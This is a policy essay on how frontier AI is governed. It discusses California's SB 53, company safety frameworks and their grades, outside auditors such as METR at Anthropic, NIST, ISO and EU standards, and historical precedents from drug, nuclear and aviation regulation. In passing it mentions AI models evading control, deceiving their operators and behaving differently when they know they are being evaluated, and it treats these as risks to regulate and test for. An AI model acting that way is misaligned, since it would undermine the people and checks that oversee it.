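How much the government has to enforce depends on the company's own interests. Requiring a company to plan may be enough if it would carry out a good plan for its own benefit, but if it would shelve any plan that cost money, the government also has to check what it does. AI developers already want to keep their weights from competitors, so a duty to look for security weaknesses may achieve most of what good security requires. They gain much less from announcing an incident or delaying a profitable release, so in those cases a regulator has to check both their plans and their conduct.

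In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett and co-authors propose that governments start with broad principles for frontier AI and move to specific rules as safety practices become established. A rule that prescribes particular controls is easier to enforce than a principle such as "protect model weights adequately", but changes in technology soon make the rule outdated, while the principle still applies. For each of nine safety practices, including evaluations, weight security and the reporting of vulnerabilities, they ask what level of detail a requirement should not exceed and who should specify it.

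Asking these questions about each practice separately shows which requirements can be made specific before evaluation methods mature. A legislature can set a 15-day deadline for incident reports now and leave the duty to evaluate models as a principle until evaluators agree on methods.

### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

Determining whom SB 53 covers does not require testing any model. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and its fuller duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Engineers and accountants can establish both numbers from ordinary records. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

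The law also partly sets a risk tolerance. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading control. The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable, since it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Because the harm must occur in a single incident, the definition also excludes most of the slow harms that company frameworks omit.

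The developer decides almost everything that depends on capability tests, including the thresholds, the tests, the safeguards and the role of third parties. The law does not require a developer to pause at any level of danger, but the developer must follow the framework it has published, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

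A company that is liable for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer of them. The size of the fine is a further weakness. A company has a financial reason to comply only if

q × F > S

where q is the chance that the state detects and punishes a breach, F is the fine and S is what the company saves by the breach. Suppose that it saves $5 million by skipping a round of testing that it had promised. Even if the state is certain to punish it, the company comes out ahead unless the Attorney General can count at least six violations. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue at which the fuller duties begin, so damage to a company's reputation may deter it more than the fine does.

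Supporters see the discretion as a deliberate choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating more evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Under this approach, early rules supply some of the knowledge that later, more specific rules need, whereas the argument for waiting puts the knowledge before the rules.

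Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step but say that California still has to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They know the system well, and one of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reaches a similar judgement in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

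So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally. But SB 53 itself gives the state no right to inspect a developer's systems and does not require an outside audit. It also exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly see an annual digest with the names removed. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the technology industry's lobbying weakened the bill, which lost safety and liability provisions. This political history explains some of the gaps better than the state of evaluation science does.

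California began to fill the gap in verification in September 2026 with two laws described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

### What companies lose marks for

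The blogger who argued for waiting also thought that criticisms of frameworks are mostly criticisms of evaluations. The grades that Stelling and colleagues gave twelve company frameworks provide a way to test this. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, 780 scores in all, and recorded the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54%.

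The main weaknesses sort as follows. The last column is a judgement about what it would take to fix each one.

| Weakness | Finding | Does the remedy need better capability tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of risk | Median 0%; Anthropic 75%; G42, Cohere and Microsoft 25% each | No |
| Internal audit | Seven of twelve companies score 0% | No |
| Final say over safety decisions | Unclear who decides or holds a veto | No |
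| Revisions | Some companies weakened commitments without clear justification | No |
| Limits relative to competitors | Several companies measure risk against what rivals have released | Not to drop the comparison |
| Search for unknown risks | Most companies near zero | Not to commit to a search, but partly to do it well |
| Risk tolerance | Every company below 25% | Not to choose one, but to show that a model stays within it |
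| Matching safeguards to thresholds | Companies may be unable to show that the two correspond | Largely |
| Safeguards against loss of control | Mostly open research directions | Yes, and better safeguards too |

The heading with the lowest best-practice score, "risk analysis and evaluation", covers setting a risk tolerance and turning it into measurable thresholds for both danger and the strength of safeguards. Some of the marks are missing because companies have not decided how much risk to accept, and better testing would not remove the need for that decision.

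By a rough calculation, a typical company would raise its score more by improving governance than by improving risk analysis and evaluation. The four headings seem to carry about equal weight, since their best-practice scores (75%, 54%, 47% and 39%) average to the reported 54%. A company with the median score under every heading would therefore get about 18.5%. Its total would rise to about 32%, close to Anthropic's, if it copied only the best practice in governance, but to just 24% if it copied only the best practice in risk analysis and evaluation.

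So the blogger's claim is wrong for the typical framework, but it is stronger when applied to the industry's best practice. About a third of the gap between 54% and full marks is in risk analysis and evaluation, and only about a seventh is in governance. Some of the rest, such as proven safeguards against loss of control, also depends on further research.

The calculation favors process requirements in one respect, because Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is. A company could gain many of those 14 points by adding a few pages describing committees.

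### Compliance on paper

Critics' best argument against process requirements is that a company can appoint a risk officer, publish a framework, hold quarterly meetings and still release a dangerous model. Coglianese and Lazer warn that companies may treat planning as a paper exercise and choose the plan that costs them least. If the rules require only "appropriate" measures, an inspector has trouble objecting, and a sympathetic one can interpret the vague wording in the company's favour. Under a Massachusetts law, companies must write plans to reduce their use of toxic chemicals, but they need not follow the plans or show them to the public.

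Stelling and colleagues found that most companies' AI frameworks use vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company can keep a promise to consider a pause without pausing, so an auditor will almost always find that it complied. The researchers conclude that current frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own practice than for letting outsiders hold them to account.

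An audit therefore needs a standard to audit against. In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, Brundage distinguishes three things AI governance needs: an agreed account of what counts as safe enough, reasons for companies to meet it, and evidence that they do. Transparency, outside assessment and whistleblowing supply evidence but not the standard, and a standard for dangerous capabilities needs tests that people trust. On this view, process requirements only postpone the need for such tests, because the auditor eventually has to ask whether the model is safe.

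Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the accord commits the companies to independent evaluations. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms do not include a standard for the auditor to apply, so a company that hired a lenient auditor might keep its pledge without changing anything.

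Auditors also depend on the companies they examine. Coglianese and Lazer expect private certifiers to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors because certifiers want to keep their clients, and they cite the accounting scandals of their day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics of AI auditing draw the same comparison, and that some conclude only state regulation is enough. Even so, California and dozens of countries want to make audits mandatory while lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

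### Anthropic's terms for evaluators

The terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 address some of these problems. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, in general, the models' architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it hides. These terms are better than those for METR's June examination of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block some conclusions.

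METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, and it can publish without Anthropic's approval. Evaluators in the middle tier can too, but they receive less information. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on the lowest tier's terms. A company could truthfully state that "independent evaluators took part" in any of these cases, so a disclosure rule should also require the company to say who could stop publication.

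Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists what Anthropic expects of evaluators: deep expertise, independence, access that includes training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. Independence means holding no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations. METR takes no funding from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware, so it lacks the most obvious motive for leniency. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who examines them. NDTV reports that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

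Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator and has legal authority, whereas METR works under an agreement with the company it examines. A state could narrow this difference by assigning auditors from a registry such as California's and paying them from a fee on developers.

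### What an auditor can check now

An auditor with this much access can check a company's public claims against what the company knows, which does not require mature tests. If staff have recorded doubts about a safeguard that the company publicly calls reliable, the auditor can report the contradiction without deciding how dangerous the model is. Such a finding has legal weight because SB 53 bans misleading statements. This method catches concealment, but it fails when the company has honestly misjudged its own model.

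Regulators can also write process requirements more precisely, which makes them harder to satisfy only on paper. Coglianese and Lazer contrast the Massachusetts law, which requires companies to evaluate "appropriate" technologies, with federal rules on chemical accidents. The federal rules require refresher training at least every three years and written steps for starting a process, running it normally, shutting it down in an emergency and restarting it afterwards. A rule for AI developers could require the same for a training run or a test. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an inspector could have asked OpenAI who had the authority to stop a test after an alert and on what grounds, and then timed a drill.

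Too much detail takes away the flexibility that makes management-based rules attractive when technology changes fast. Coglianese and Lazer describe a common compromise, in which regulators keep the binding rule general and publish specific guidance that companies may depart from if they can justify it.

Regulators could also approve plans in advance. Canada does this for fish processors, while the United States, which has fewer resources for inspection, reviews their plans afterwards. Early involvement helps most when nobody can specify a good plan beforehand, as with AI. It takes the most work when there are many sites to cover, but only twelve companies had published frontier frameworks by the end of 2025. Expertise would be the harder problem. Coglianese and Lazer cite an official finding that American meat inspectors typically lacked the technical knowledge to judge the new food safety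 plans, and a state agency would find AI developers' plans even harder to judge.

Process requirements are still not sufficient on their own. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judge that management-based strategies can yield positive results, but not large or reliable enough ones to be the mainstay of environmental protection. In its meat rules, the Department of Agriculture sensibly added limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning requirements, even though the tests use few samples and meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. The tests would be inadequate as the main form of regulation, but they can reveal contaminated meat at a plant with perfect paperwork. Capability tests could similarly supplement process requirements in an AI framework well before they are good enough to be its main basis.

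California may soon attempt such a combination. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout development, report more incidents and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency, and it could cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

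The shutdown procedures and wider incident reports could come first, since an inspector can watch a company switch a model off. Independent testing would remove some conflicts of interest, but the testers would have the same trouble with elicitation and evaluation awareness as the companies. The cap would be hardest to enforce, because the state would have to measure how much of the research an AI system had done, and Anthropic and its critics could not agree on whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at a single company.

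## What standards committees have produced so far

Committees have been writing AI standards for several years, so there is a record of what deliberate design achieves while tests are immature. The international bodies define a standard as a document that members agree on by consensus and a recognised organisation approves. If the argument for waiting is right, the gaps in these standards should fall where nobody can yet measure the risk. But committees may also leave gaps because members disagree about values, procedures are slow, or governments and companies would rather not settle the matter.

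### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and later added a profile for generative AI. NIST asks an organisation to record why it is developing a system, what the system requires, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting will matter, and to map its effects on individuals, communities and society. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this framework and others leave unsolved for the most advanced systems.

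This gives the organisation questions to answer but leaves the answers to its judgement. The survey found that tools for assessing impact, including NIST's, do not settle which effects to assess. Organisations are left unsure whether to assess well-being, fairness, privacy or safety, and how to do so. Better tests would help with how to assess these effects, but not with deciding how much privacy to give up for safety.

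The framework's focus on intended use causes more trouble, because other companies adapt general-purpose models for uses the original developers never considered. According to the survey, most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. They could start doing this now without new science.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework addresses uncertainty through continual revision, which its "Govern" and "Measure" functions both emphasise. An organisation can therefore start using the framework before it has good measurements, but revision alone is not enough to determine when a system has become too dangerous to use.

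Politics has also affected NIST's work. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce turned the AI Safety Institute inside NIST into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that the announcement described the centre as "pro-innovation, pro-science" and made evaluations central to the centre's work. The risk framework outlasted the change, and the survey still used the 2023 text in April 2026.

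### The ISO and IEC standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee with 45 participating countries and 25 observers. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, which uses fairness in large language models as its example. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop.

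ISO and IEC have published a vocabulary (ISO/IEC 22989), guidance on managing AI risk (ISO/IEC 23894) and a standard for managing an organisation's AI work as a whole (ISO/IEC 42001). Under the risk guidance, an organisation should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to determine the level of risk, and how to account for several risks in combination. The organisation also decides what level of risk is acceptable.

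Both the risk guidance and the management standard date from 2023 and mainly cover AI systems built for one task. ISO usually reviews its standards every five years, so their review would come in 2028. A company that wants guidance on an autonomous agent today has to adapt documents written for simpler systems.

Some gaps have nothing to do with measurement. Under the American four-fifths rule, an employer may be discriminating if it selects a protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. If half the men who apply get an interview, a rate below 40% for women would be a warning sign. Anyone with the hiring records can do this calculation. Yet one interviewee said that Britain's equality laws would make it illegal to deploy a standard there that followed the rule. An international committee cannot solve that problem with better data. One of the joint committee's reports,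 ISO/IEC TR 24027, avoids the dispute by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy and not dealing directly with fairness.

Other gaps result from the committees' procedures. Each country has one vote, but interviewees said that large technology companies place experts on several national committees and so influence several votes. One said that well-paid company staff spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Efforts to include more people have slowed the work further, because new members reopened questions the others had nearly agreed on.

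### Company frameworks and international standards compared

Companies wrote their own frameworks much faster and with far fewer people involved. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards, including ISO 31000 (risk in any organisation), ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC Guide 51 (safety).

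| Step | Company frameworks | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Name an officer or group, but seldom promise resources | Hold top management accountable, separate oversight from management and require enough resources |
| Finding risks | Start from a short preset list | Require a broad search and give no list |
| Limits | Set capability thresholds, mostly in words and with little justification | Ask for criteria based on severity and likelihood |
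| Analysis | Rely mainly on model evaluations | Recommend several methods and a check of existing safeguards |
| Decision | Tie results to responses such as withholding a release | Allow many responses and require a record of the decision |

The companies' frameworks were ahead of the standards in some respects. Several include channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address. They also include outside testing, which risk standards rarely mention. Anthropic and Microsoft run a quick first assessment to decide whether a model needs a more thorough one.

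The standards are stricter than AI companies about reusing evidence. ISO 14971, which covers medical devices, allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could affect hazards. Meta uses comparable models to decide which evaluations to run, and Anthropic tests more fully when a model is notably more capable than earlier ones. Neither makes clear whether it examines the differences as carefully as ISO 14971 requires. Both could adopt the medical rule now, since it requires them to explain a comparison they already make.

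Neither the standards nor the companies' documents make clear how a model's test scores relate to risk, although the standards call for an estimate of likelihood or severity and the companies have the scores. The argument for waiting is right on this point, because nobody yet has a reliable method for turning a score on a biology test into a probability of an attack. The other weaknesses in the table mostly concern decisions and paperwork. However, the memo compares documents, and a company may do more internally than it publishes.

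### Europe's late standards

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components in machinery. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement.

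According to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. By late October 2026, only one standard had reached the Official Journal, and the rest were still in development.

That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to make sure it complies. CEN-CENELEC released the draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), for public comment in October 2025 and approved the final text in June 2026. The draft explained that quality could be understood as compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. The standard therefore helps a company organise its compliance, but it cannot replace the missing standards on what those requirements entail. *Horizon Scanner* (2026),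 a bulletin from the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the presumption of conformity as covering Article 17 of the Act, which deals with quality management.

EN 18286 is a good test of the claim that missing measurement methods cause the delays, because it covers company procedures and does not depend on better ways to test models. It still took 37 months from request to approval, about as long as ISO's slowest track. The Commission requested the standard 14 months before the EU published the final Act, so the drafters began with an unfinished law. Counted from the Act's publication in July 2024, the work took 23 months, which is normal for an international standard. Ordinary committee procedure and an optimistic deadline explain most of this delay. Measurement may well matter more for the standards still in development, particularly any that specify how well a system must perform.

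The committee also has more than 200 registered experts, according to the European Commission (2025), which said that civil society had more representatives than in work on other safety rules. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, a consumer organisation, with contributing to EN 18286 from the start. But outsiders cannot easily see how the members reach agreement. A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the public had no access to the committee's agendas and minutes.

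The European Ombudsman asked how the Commission would review the substance of the standards, whether it had the expertise to do so, and whether it would write its own "common specifications" if the standards were deficient. Its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed in November. Harmonised standards form part of EU law, so a closed committee of volunteers is in effect supplying the details of legislation. Opening the meetings would make the result more legitimate, though it might slow the work further.

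The delay led legislators to change the Act. A 2026 regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. These are postponements of 16 and 12 months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The purpose was to allow time for standards and other support, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

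Late standards were only one of the reasons; the Parliament's researchers also mention difficulty in setting up national governance. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification* attributes this partly to member states' struggle to appoint enforcers. Immature evaluation methods do not explain a government's failure to choose a regulator.

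Still, this is the best evidence in the record for waiting. Legislators set dates before anyone had written the details, and then had to push the dates back. They also postponed more than the missing standards required. Companies can already follow the quality management standard, so legislators could have let the duty it supports start first, but they delayed it along with the rest of the high-risk rules.

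### The Code of Practice

The Act treats general-purpose models separately, and its rules for them began to apply on 2 August 2025. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. The Commission points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The Parliament's researchers note that, unlike harmonised standards, the Code does not give developers who follow it a presumption of conformity.

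Each developer writes its own framework under the Code, as under California's SB 53. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines Commitment 8, which concerns who manages systemic risk inside the company. The developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. It must also describe this arrangement in its framework, give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture.

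None of this requires a capability test. Stelling and colleagues found that companies scored badly on these matters when left to themselves, so the commitment addresses a real weakness. But it also shows that a requirement can be vague for reasons other than immature science. The Commission published its report because developers needed help interpreting the commitment, especially the measure on assigning responsibilities. The report draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. The drafters could have included much of that in 2025, though a longer text would have given the parties more to disagree about.

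The European rules for hiring software will take effect 28 months after the rules for general-purpose models did. This order fits poorly with the argument for waiting. Roberts and Ziosi report that researchers understand bias well in systems that sort people into groups, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and much less well in large language models. If the maturity of measurement determined which rules could come first, hiring software would have been regulated long before general-purpose models.

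The difference is partly due to the choice of instrument. A code that lets each developer write its own framework can take effect sooner because it doesn't require agreement on every technical detail, whereas a harmonised standard has to be precise enough to support a legal presumption. But the code also leaves authorities with less to enforce, because they have to judge a dozen different documents instead of checking each company against one text.

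### Settled issues and moving ones

Because of this difference in speed, Roberts and Ziosi argue that traditional standards bodies should handle well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and leave "leading-edge" technical questions to more agile organisations such as industry consortia and government AI institutes.

The argument depends on a distinction between standards, which give rules and processes, and specifications, which give detailed technical requirements. For a shipping container, one document can serve as both, because a manufacturer needs little beyond the dimensions and the loads it must bear. For advanced AI, a standard might require a developer to test for dangerous answers, while a separate specification would list the questions to ask and explain how to score the answers. The specification could then change every few months without any revision to the standard. MLCommons,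 an engineering consortium, already produces benchmarks that could serve as specifications.

Roberts and Ziosi consider two alternatives. One is to replace the traditional standards bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO tried to write standards and lost to the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. But internet companies needed common standards for their equipment to work together. AI products work without a safety standard, so AI companies have less reason to agree on a demanding one. Governments also already know how to use the traditional bodies to apply pressure. The other alternative is for those bodies to use their fast-track procedures more, but Roberts and Ziosi think these would still be too slow and would weaken the scrutiny that gives standards their authority.

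The proposal fits the evidence on process requirements well. Information security is a trailing-edge subject with its own international standard, ISO/IEC 27001, so a committee can say a good deal about protecting model weights. Testing whether a model deceives its operators is at the leading edge.

The proposal's weakness is that leading-edge work also involves value judgements. Someone who specifies a test for dangerous biological help has to decide what counts as dangerous. The agile bodies work more closely with AI companies and involve fewer outsiders than the traditional committees do. Interviewees said OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from those committees and preferred the newer bodies. A formal link between the two kinds of body would help, but Roberts and Ziosi found that the AI institutes' relations with standards bodies appeared weak. They also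 caution that their one case, fairness in language models, may not represent every subject.

### Whether the standard or the test comes first

Abdu and Jacobs object to letting tests replace standards. In other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and testers then check products against it. In AI, companies and researchers publish evaluations without any such agreement and describe them in the language of standards. Abdu and Jacobs call this the "standards metaphor". It makes a benchmark seem as authoritative as an agreed standard, and it makes its builders look like experts on child safety or elections.

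New benchmarks appear constantly and there is little consensus on which one suits which purpose, so developers can choose to report those on which their models do well. Abdu and Jacobs quote the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds benchmarks and sees them "as both technical tools and diplomatic levers".

Abdu and Jacobs therefore want standards to come before evaluations, the reverse of the order in *Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3*. They also suspect that calling the science immature serves the industry. Their example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with aircraft and cars. They read this as a case for delaying regulation. The passage they quote does not go that far, since Amodei asks for money for measurement so that a testing regime will work. But a company that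 opposed regulation could use his remark to argue for delay.

Whether the framework or the evaluation methods should come first depends on the part of the standard. A committee can decide which harms matter, and whose interests count, before anyone has built a test. If it leaves this to the testers, they will probably choose whatever is easiest to score. But a committee cannot say how to draw out a model's full ability until testers know how much the harness and settings affect the score. Abdu and Jacobs partly allow for this, because they want AI experts to help turn each concept into something measurable. They also doubt that formal approval would fix the problems with today's evaluations, and think it might only make weak tests harder to challenge.

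### Two readings of the record

The missing link between test scores and harm is clearly a measurement problem, but the committees' other shortcomings may not be. Only one European standard has appeared in more than three years, and the delay affected even a standard on company procedures. International guidance sets no limit on risk, but choosing how much risk to accept is a political decision, which an international committee of technical experts has little authority to make.

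In their 2026 survey, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues sort open problems into those that reflect a lack of scientific consensus, those where advanced AI does not fit established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. This gives a rough way to check how often science is the obstacle. Of the ten problems in their chapter on planning, which covers the scope and objectives of risk management and the criteria for acceptable risk, five are problems of fit, five are problems of implementation, and none reflects a lack of scientific consensus.

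One implementation problem is the choice of baseline when developers count only the risk a new model adds. Some compare it with their own previous model. Suppose a company accepts any model that is at most 10% riskier than the last. Each release passes, but after ten releases the risk could be about 2.6 times the original. Even perfect tests would not prevent this. The company would have to keep a fixed baseline, or follow a principle from European transport regulation that a new system may add no risk beyond the existing state of the art.

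Planning is the stage furthest from testing, so this count understates how much measurement matters to a framework as a whole. Unsettled science is likely to be a bigger obstacle in risk analysis, where model evaluations are used most. The survey describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus across the field and warns that an area with few listed problems may just be poorly understood.

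The evidence better supports the view that committees have produced usable partial standards although tests are immature. They have agreed on a vocabulary, a sequence of steps for managing risk, a management system that an auditor can certify and, in Europe, a set of responsibilities that a developer has to assign. But few companies use the international standards. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some companies had begun to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, but that they were the exception. The interviewees blamed weak incentives and a confusing number of overlapping documents. EN 18286 has a better chance of wide use because European law rewards companies for following it.

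## Whether rules help evaluation methods mature

People who advise waiting for evaluation methods to mature before making rules assume that the methods will improve in the meantime. They may, since researchers have their own reasons to want better tests. But if tests improve mainly because a rule requires someone to run them and defend the results, delaying the rule would also delay the improvement, possibly indefinitely.

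### Three routes to mature methods

*Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3* imagines three ways in which AI evaluation could arrive at formal specifications that the whole field shares:

- A regulator demands them, and companies can no longer each decide for themselves what a test should certify.
- A company finds a technique that works only if benchmarks share a specification language, such as a way to detect whether several models saw the same test questions in training. Its competitors then have to adopt the language or fall behind.
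- A researcher proves a bound on the chance that an adversary fools an evaluation, and later papers have to match the theorem or explain why they can't.

The blogger thinks that any one of these would probably be enough and that none has happened yet. Regulation seems the most likely in the near term, because companies respond to regulators faster than to academic results. But that is hard to reconcile with the advice to wait, because someone would have to write the rules while evaluation methods are still immature.

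The blogger could reply that the rule and the framework are different documents. A regulator could require companies to specify their tests in a common form now, then use the results to help write a complete framework years later. That position is consistent, but it means adopting a partial standard today, which is what most opponents of waiting want.

The technique is a less dependable route because companies will adopt it only if they gain from making their tests comparable. They can now choose to report the benchmarks on which their models do well, and a shared language would take that freedom away. A government can fund research toward the theorem, but it can't require researchers to succeed.

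### How tests matured in other fields

Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers have to show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check again later. The industries did not start out with all of these practices, and the order in which they adopted rules and tests varies.

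American drug law gives some support to each side. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" rather than a particular kind of study, so the duty could become stricter as methods improved. The modern randomised trial came from Britain, where the Medical Research Council published its trial of streptomycin, a treatment for tuberculosis, in 1948. No drug law had required that trial. In 1962 Congress began to require well-controlled studies of whether a drug works, and in 1970 the FDA defined such studies in detail.

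Under a vague 1938 law, the FDA kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, off the American market. Its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the manufacturer's evidence of safety inadequate. Supporters of waiting can point out that Congress could not have required modern randomised trials in 1938. The law's major omission was that it did not require evidence of effectiveness, and when reviewers later re-examined more than 3,000 products approved under it, they found roughly 1,000 ineffective. AI regulators could quite easily place the same burden of proof on developers. Trials would be harder to copy, because a drug's molecule stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer may replace its model before the trial ends.

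In nuclear power, safety rules came about two decades before large-scale probabilistic risk assessment. The United States licensed commercial reactors from the 1950s, and its regulators required designs to withstand a list of accidents chosen by expert judgement, above all the sudden rupture of a large cooling pipe. The regulators commissioned the Reactor Safety Study, which introduced probabilistic risk assessment on a large scale in 1975. It suggested that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than a large rupture. Four years later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted. Regulators then took the probabilistic method much more seriously, and in 1988 they asked plant owners to search every plant for weak points.

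The early rules had concentrated on a large rupture, but a different accident happened. The containment building, which engineers had designed for the rupture, still kept most of the radioactive material inside. A framework for AI could similarly require protections that help in many scenarios, such as properly isolated test environments, before anyone knows which scenario is most likely. But it would lack the data available to nuclear analysts, who could look up how often pumps and valves fail and had years to study each design.

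American officials began certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, decades before engineers could estimate a design's chance of catastrophic failure. The Act also required the government to investigate accidents and publish their causes, and engineers gradually learned from these what to test. Certification could still mislead. The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, and two of them broke up in the air in 1954 after about 1,300 and 900 flights. A section of fuselage had survived more than 16,000 simulated flights on the ground, but engineers had earlier subjected it to much higher pressure. That made the metal around its weak points more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the passenger aircraft, so the test result did not apply to them.

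Investigators found the fault in the Comet by recovering wreckage from the sea and repeating the pressure cycles on a whole aircraft in a water tank. Rerunning an AI model costs far less, if the developer has kept the logs and someone has reported the failure. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for incident reporting than for numerical safety limits, which depend on knowing how the parts of a design fail.

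In cryptography, the blogger's own model of a mature field, a government standard also came before the formal definitions. The US National Bureau of Standards asked for proposals in 1973 and issued the Data Encryption Standard in 1977. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a formal definition of secure encryption in 1982, when organisations had already been using the standard for five years. Under their definition, roughly, encryption is secure if someone who intercepts an encrypted message cannot feasibly learn anything about its contents that they could not have worked out without it.

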